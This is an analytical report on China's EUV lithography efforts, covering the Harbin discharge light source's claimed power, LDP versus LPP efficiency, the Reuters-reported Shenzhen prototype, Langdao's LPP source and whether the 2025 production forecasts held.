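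A source could therefore fail in this market even if its physics were better, so Ushio's retreat does not prove that LDP had reached its limit. Most likely, ASML backed LPP because of the physics, the money determined how fast LPP improved, and the purchase left other source makers with almost no customers.

ASML's lead has grown since. It had a 500-watt prototype by 2022, and Hummler (2024), in *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput*, attributes a gain of 60 wafers an hour on the NXE:3800E scanner to source power above 500 watts. According to van Gerven, the strongest source now in industrial use delivers 600 watts. News of a 1,000-watt source came in February 2026, although ASML dates the first successful demonstration to April 2025. A spokesperson told van Gerven that no obstacles remain to industrializing it, while ASML's head of source research expects this to take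 "some time". Nellis (2026), in *ASML announces chip manufacturing breakthrough*, reported that the 1,000-watt source could raise chip output by up to 50% by the end of the decade.

### The 100 watts from Harbin

Asia Times puts the output of Zhao's LDP source in Harbin at "around 100 watts", citing only "Chinese media". It does not say where in the system the power was measured or whether the source ran continuously. The institute's own description, as quoted on SemiWiki, has no figure in watts.

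Depending on where the power was measured, a scanner might be able to use only a tenth of the reported figure, or less. Years before the imec machine, XTREME generated 400 watts of EUV light with a tin discharge but estimated that a scanner could use only 50 watts, according to *EUV Source Power Reported Up*. The Harbin group's 2018 xenon prototype lost a larger share. It emitted 1.4 watts into the half-sphere, and the team estimated that about 100 milliwatts, or 7%, reached the intermediate focus. If the new figure also describes light in the half-sphere, the same ratio would leave a scanner with 7 watts, less than Cymer's customers had in 2012.

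If the reported 100 watts is continuous power at the intermediate focus, Harbin has more than tripled XTREME's continuous record. This is possible, since with 10% transmission it would take about 63 kilowatts of input power, not much more than XTREME's largest configuration. It would also be a thousandfold increase on the 2018 prototype, which still had unstable discharges and short-lived electronics. A change from xenon to tin and a much larger power supply could account for part of that increase. A reporter could also have mistaken the prototype's 100 milliwatts for 100 watts, though the only evidence for this is the matching number. The figure was reported without a measuring point, so it is weak evidence of how much power the source delivers.

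### Does LDP use less energy?

ASML and XTREME calculated conversion efficiency from different inputs, which may explain why Harbin's claim of high efficiency looks odd beside ASML's numbers. ASML's figure for LPP, more than 5%, is the share of the laser light hitting the tin that becomes EUV light, and it leaves out the electricity lost in making the laser light. XTREME's best collectable value, 2.1%, is a share of the electrical energy in the capacitors.

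A fair comparison of the two methods counts the electricity each draws from the wall. Mizoguchi puts the electrical input of ASML's carbon dioxide laser at more than 1 megawatt, which he considers close to the practical limit for a chip factory. If that laser drives a 600-watt source, less than 0.06% of its electricity reaches the intermediate focus as EUV light. An LDP source of the same power would need 375 kilowatts in its capacitors, or about 470 kilowatts from the wall, assuming an 80% efficient power supply. Neither figure includes pumps and cooling, and the LDP figure also omits the small trigger laser.

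On these numbers LDP would use about half the electricity, so the claim may well be true of the method. Wang, Wang and Zuo also say discharge sources have higher wall-plug efficiency, though they are writing about mask inspection. But the advantage depends on an efficient source. At the 0.23% efficiency that Wang, Xuan and colleagues simulated for their slow circuit, and the same 10% transmission, 600 watts would take 2.6 megawatts. More importantly, nobody has shown an LDP source at 600 watts. Hutcheson had reason to be wary when social-media posts praised China's source for "better energy efficiency".

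### Can LDP be scaled up?

Analysts cited by Asia Times say that companies use LDP to inspect masks and test resists rather than to print chips because the underlying physics makes it hard to scale. The record since 2012 fits their view but is weak evidence for it, because Ushio had no reason to build a 150-kilowatt source for mask inspection.

XTREME's scaling experiments offer some support for LDP. On a test stand, Küpper and colleagues raised the stored energy from 3 to 10 joules, and the collectable light rose from 64 to 151 millijoules while the plasma stayed small enough for the optics. They also replaced the single trigger pulse with shaped laser pulses that control how the tin vapour spreads before the current arrives. Together with a better-matched circuit, this raised efficiency by a factor of up to 1.8. They cited a run at 40,000 discharges a second and a proof of principle at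 100,000. They concluded that more than 200 watts was achievable, with pulses of up to 12 joules and rates between 20,000 and 100,000 a second.

These experiments tested the factors of the power formula one at a time. The 40,000-a-second run lasted 5,000 pulses, or an eighth of a second. XTREME's slides on the 100,000-a-second result describe interlaced low-energy pulses and define the frequency by the gap between two pulses, about 10 microseconds. This shows that the plasma can clear in time for the next discharge, but not that the discs can survive such a rate at 10 joules per pulse, because the heat they must carry away depends on the product of rate and energy. At 250 watts, the discs and their liquid tin would have to handle roughly ten times the power that Ushio's source handles today. XTREME's results leave no known physical barrier to this, but nobody has published a solution to the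 engineering problem.

A Chinese chipmaker may not need 250 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* argues that a domestic 7 nm-class chip is better than none, even with low yields, and TechPowerUp made a similar case for a Huawei scanner, whatever it costs. As a rough estimate based on ASML's 2012 forecast, a 30-watt source would expose 18 wafers an hour, or about 320 a day if it ran 75% of the time. If each chip needs ten EUV layers, the chipmaker could finish about 1,000 wafers a month. With a true 100 watts, it could finish about 3,500. Both estimates are probably too high, because current resists may need a higher dose than ASML assumed in 2012.

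That output could be enough for trial production, since imec developed processes with far less light. For mass production, a chipmaker would need about 15 of the 30-watt scanners to match one current ASML machine running 90% of the time, and each would need its own EUV mirrors and precision stages.

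## From a light source to a working machine: what is known by late 2026

The posts of March 2025 claimed that a complete machine was under test but described only its light source. In May 2025 Hutcheson objected to media reports that called China's LDP source an EUV tool, writing that it was "little more than a lightbulb", a version of 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power. The source also accounts for only 15–20% of a scanner's value, according to brokers' estimates cited by 王 and colleagues on the Chinese business site TMTPost, compared with 24–33% for the optics and 12–15% for the wafer stages.

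### What a scanner needs besides light

An EUV scanner forms its image with mirrors, and any error in their shape blurs the pattern. By a common rule of optics, an image stays sharp if the combined error in the light waves is below a fourteenth of the wavelength. A bump on a mirror changes the light's path by twice its own height, and unrelated errors on N mirrors add up in proportion to √N. Each mirror may therefore have an average error of

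σ = λ / (28 × √N)

With 13.5-nanometre light and the six mirrors of ASML's standard projection optics, the allowed error in each mirror's shape is 0.2 nanometres, about the width of a silicon atom. A given amount of fine roughness scatters about 200 times more light at 13.5 nanometres than at 193. Each mirror also has dozens of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, which must be even across the whole mirror. The light must travel entirely in a vacuum, because air absorbs EUV.

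The stages that carry the mask and the wafer have to move in step while the scanner sweeps a narrow strip of light across them. TrendForce cites Intel's figures of 175 wafers an hour and an overlay of 0.7 nanometres for the EXE:5200B, one of ASML's newest models. That is about 21 seconds per wafer, including loading and alignment. The Chinese DUV machine behind the autumn 2024 rumour had an overlay of 8 nanometres, more than ten times as large.

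EUV masks are mirrors too, with the chip pattern in a light-absorbing layer on top. A defect buried under the reflecting layers can print on every chip, so mask makers look for defects with 13.5-nanometre light. Ushio's LDP sources supply this light.

An EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a 193-nanometre photon, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many photons. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, only about 20 photons fall on each square nanometre of the resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and the resist absorbs just some of them. Random variation in the number absorbed makes the edges of printed lines rough. Lowering the dose makes them rougher, which limits how far a chipmaker can compensate for a weak source by using a more sensitive resist.

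All these parts must also work at the same time. If a scanner had ten subsystems that each ran 98% of the time and failed independently, the whole machine would run only 82% of the time. XTREME's source at imec, a single subsystem, ran just over 75% of the time on average.

### Who is reported to build the parts

Asia Times, citing Chinese media coverage of the Dongguan rumour, reported that the Harbin Institute of Technology was responsible for the light source, the Changchun institute for the optics, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography company, for assembling the machine. Huawei and SiCarrier, an equipment maker backed by the city of Shenzhen, reportedly coordinated more than 3,000 researchers. This account doesn't include who was responsible for the stages, masks or resist, and it is as weakly supported as the rumour itself.

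Later reporting supports Huawei's part in it. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes the company as a central organiser that backs lithography suppliers and connects them with chipmakers such as SMIC. But according to TrendForce, Chinese chip-industry leaders writing in a Chinese journal in early 2026 still called their industry "small, fragmented and weak" and argued that building a Chinese ASML would take a coordinated national effort with pooled money and staff.

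### The Shenzhen prototype

Much better evidence of a Chinese EUV machine appeared on 17 December 2025. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The prototype, finished in early 2025, filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not yet produced working chips.

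Reuters relied on two anonymous sources with knowledge of the project and supported parts of the surrounding story with patent filings, recruitment notices, court documents and auction listings. One recruit from ASML received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components of EUV and DUV machines while a camera filmed each desk.

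The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. One source told Reuters that Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. Staff on the semiconductor teams often sleep at work, and Huawei keeps the teams apart so that they don't know about each other's work. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters.

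The prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because its builders have struggled to obtain mirror systems like those of Carl Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. The Changchun institute got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. The builders also took components from older ASML machines and used export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Salvage can supply one prototype, but series production would need new parts, most of which China would have to make.

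Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) treats the machine as a prototype light source and reliable EUV generation as a difficult first step. Reuters describes a more advanced machine, in which the light enters an optical system, but gives no figures for source power, numerical aperture, overlay or throughput. The phrase "no working chips" also leaves open whether the machine has printed test patterns.

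The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips followed 18 years later, in 2019. At that pace, a prototype finished in early 2025 would lead to commercial chips in 2043.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. But Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that success was technically feasible and only the timeline was in question, because China could follow an existing commercial example. Koch's test was whether the light source "has enough power, is reliable, and doesn't generate too much contamination". Reuters gives no information on these points.

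Two days after the Reuters report, the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, published a commentary telling Reuters not to be anxious about China's progress. As Asia Times summarizes it, the commentary criticized the use of unnamed sources and attributed the story to Western unease. It did not deny that the laboratory exists. The lack of a denial is weak support for Reuters, because a party newspaper might stay silent about a secret programme or welcome the impression that China has one.

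### Was this the machine rumoured in Dongguan?

| | Posts of March 2025 | Reuters, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Huawei's site in Dongguan | High-security laboratory in Shenzhen |
| Stage in early 2025 | Under test | Just finished, then under test |
| Builders | Chinese, otherwise unnamed | Former ASML engineers and state institutes, with Huawei coordinating |
| Light source | LDP | Type not stated |
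| First chips | Trial production in 2025 | Goal of 2028, more likely 2030 |

The dates match well, and Dongguan borders Shenzhen. The Changchun institute, whose name is on the photographed interferometer, also worked on the Shenzhen prototype. Someone with partial knowledge of the project could have confused the two cities, especially as Huawei keeps its teams apart.

The light source fits less well. Reuters never states which type the prototype uses. It says in one sentence that "the machines" fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, but that sentence sits between two remarks about Zeiss and repeats the usual figures for ASML's sources, so it probably describes EUV machines in general. Still, engineers who copy ASML's machines and reuse their parts would most naturally build an LPP source. The prototype also grew to many times the size of ASML's machine because its builders wanted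 more power, whereas LDP's supporters praise it for being compact.

So the posts may have been a garbled account of the Shenzhen project, with the wrong city, light source and schedule. They may equally have been a guess that happened to appear at the right time. Notebookcheck's *China successfully develops EUV machine prototype* presented the Reuters story as confirmation of earlier rumours. The Reuters story does confirm that a Chinese EUV machine was under test in southern China in early 2025 and that Huawei was involved, but it doesn't support the claims of a machine in Dongguan, an LDP source or production in 2026.

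### China's LPP sources

Reuters also mentions Lin Nan, whom it calls ASML's former head of light source technology. Lin's team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Asia Times instead describes Lin as a scientist at ASML's research division from 2015 to 2021, and found no public evidence linking Lin to Shenzhen. In October 2025 Lin moved to Beihang University.

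In a paper published in March 2025, the month of the Dongguan posts, Lin's team reported a conversion efficiency of 3.42%. They fired a 1,064-nanometre solid-state laser at tin in pulses of up to 600 millijoules. ARCNL, a Dutch research centre, had reached 3.2% in a comparable experiment in 2019. Lin's team thinks 6% is possible in theory and gives 5.5% as the commercial standard. According to a columnist quoted by Asia Times, the team chose a solid-state laser because Chinese industry already makes many of them and they avoid the patents on ASML's carbon dioxide system.

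An efficiency of 3.42% is good for this type of laser, but high output also requires a powerful laser. At that efficiency, producing 500 watts of in-band light at the plasma takes a laser of about 15 kilowatts, running continuously.

In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an LPP source at an industrial fair in Shanghai, which gives an idea of the progress Chinese companies have made public on EUV light sources. News of it spread abroad in October. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* traces the company, founded in 2024, to Tsinghua University's work on gas-discharge plasmas. Given that background, its choice of LPP over a discharge source is interesting, though the company may have had commercial reasons.

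Langdao lists an output of more than 15 watts, a 1,000-watt drive laser and over 100 hours of continuous operation, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*. Langdao does not state where it measured the output, and EconoTimes could not verify that the listed model was the one on display. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) also reports a conversion efficiency above 2%.

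The 15 watts seems to have been measured near the plasma. At 2% efficiency, a 1,000-watt laser makes 20 watts of in-band light. A collector mirror that reflects less than 70% would pass on under 14 watts even if it caught all the light, and a real mirror misses some. Delivering 15 watts at the intermediate focus would require an efficiency well above 2%. If Langdao delivers 15 watts there, a scanner could expose nine or ten wafers an hour by ASML's 2012 figures. A 100-hour run lasts just over four days, while Ushio's inspection sources run for five weeks between maintenance stops.

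Langdao's staff told the Shanghai newspaper Jiefang Daily that mass production is three to five years away, between 2029 and 2031. Their estimate covers only the light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. 王 and colleagues consider the prototype the first Chinese system to combine the laser, tin droplets, collector, vacuum and controls in one working source. If Reuters is right, the engineers in Shenzhen had secretly done this more than a year earlier.

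Jo (2026) interviewed Korean experts for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, and they were unimpressed. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-backed projects have to show results and that publicity attracts funds. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University compared Langdao with Esol, a Korean firm that has printed a pattern with its own EUV source. Ahn said Esol's result was a real achievement but meant little for commercial chip production.

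### What DUV shows about the distance to production

China's work on DUV scanners is the best available guide to how quickly it can turn a lithography prototype into a product. The Information published *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* in July 2026. The machines are immersion scanners, the most advanced kind of DUV scanner. *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (TrendForce, 2026) names the producer as Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai that brought in teams from several start-ups. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML builds 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

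Even these machines may depend on foreign optics. The Financial Times found that China's flagship DUV scanner uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). EUV mirrors are harder to make than these lenses and probably much harder to find second-hand, since ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

According to TrendForce, UBS analysts expect high-volume production of Chinese immersion DUV machines in two to five years and think a Chinese EUV tool is unlikely within ten years. They compare China's position with ASML's in about 2004, roughly 15 years before ASML began mass-producing EUV systems. Their evidence includes a rise in Chinese patents on light sources and lasers, which is a better measure of effort than of working machines. Nvidia's chief executive expects China to develop its own advanced lithography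 tools by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. His forecast is more optimistic than UBS's if it refers to EUV, but "advanced lithography" could also mean immersion DUV, in which case the two forecasts are compatible.

### Did the timetable hold?

Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, took questions about EUV from international journalists on 29 September 2026. According to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026), Yu called EUV equipment key to making advanced chips and said that China was developing it but still relied on DUV for now. Huawei later posted a summary on its X account.

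Headline writers drew opposite messages from this. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) emphasized that Huawei had confirmed the work, while ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026) emphasized that China did not have the machines. Both readings are fair. Yu spoke of China's efforts rather than Huawei's own, and the summary does not mention a date, LDP or a machine in Dongguan.

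Huawei's public product plans are also not built around having EUV, though the company could be working on it at the same time. Some of its Mate 90 phones, launched on 1 October, use chips with "LogicFolding", a design method that shortens the wiring inside a chip. Yu described it as a way to improve chips while access to some technologies is restricted. Huawei expects this approach to match the transistor density of "1.4 nm" chips by 2031. Fortune (2026) noted that large-scale production of such chips would contradict the industry's view that anything from 5 nm onwards needs ASML's EUV machines.

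The forecast of March 2025 compares with the record as follows:

| Period | Forecast | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | LDP machine under test in Dongguan | Unconfirmed; Reuters places a prototype of unstated type in Shenzhen |
| Second or third quarter of 2025 | Trial production | No credible report of it; the Shenzhen machine had made no working chips by December 2025 |
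| 2026 | Mass production | No report of EUV chips or of EUV scanners in series; in late September Yu said China still relied on DUV |

The conclusion is the same whether "production" meant chips or machines. Mass production of chips in 2026 would contradict Yu. Series production of scanners is harder to rule out, since a secret programme could hide a few machines and the press has called output of only five DUV scanners a year "mass production". But the builders would have had to solve the optics problems that Reuters described a year ago.

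One source, an anonymous blog post from February 2026, *Huawei's EUV lithography machine goes into trial production* (2026), claims that trial production took place at Huawei's Songshan Lake base in Dongguan. It gives the machine's light-source efficiency as 3.42%, but that figure comes from Lin's laboratory experiment in Shanghai, which used a different kind of source, LPP. Yu's statement seven months later also contradicts the post's claim of a historic turning point.

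Work on discharge sources continues in China. The forum thread where broadsword posted the Harbin report also contains a promotional text about a Suzhou start-up founded in 2022, whose source sends a discharge through a narrow tube. According to the text, the source produces 120 watts, which is enough for basic EUV lithography, but there is no mention of where that power is measured. The company was seeking money to refine its prototype and aimed to start selling in 2026 and reach mass production by 2030.
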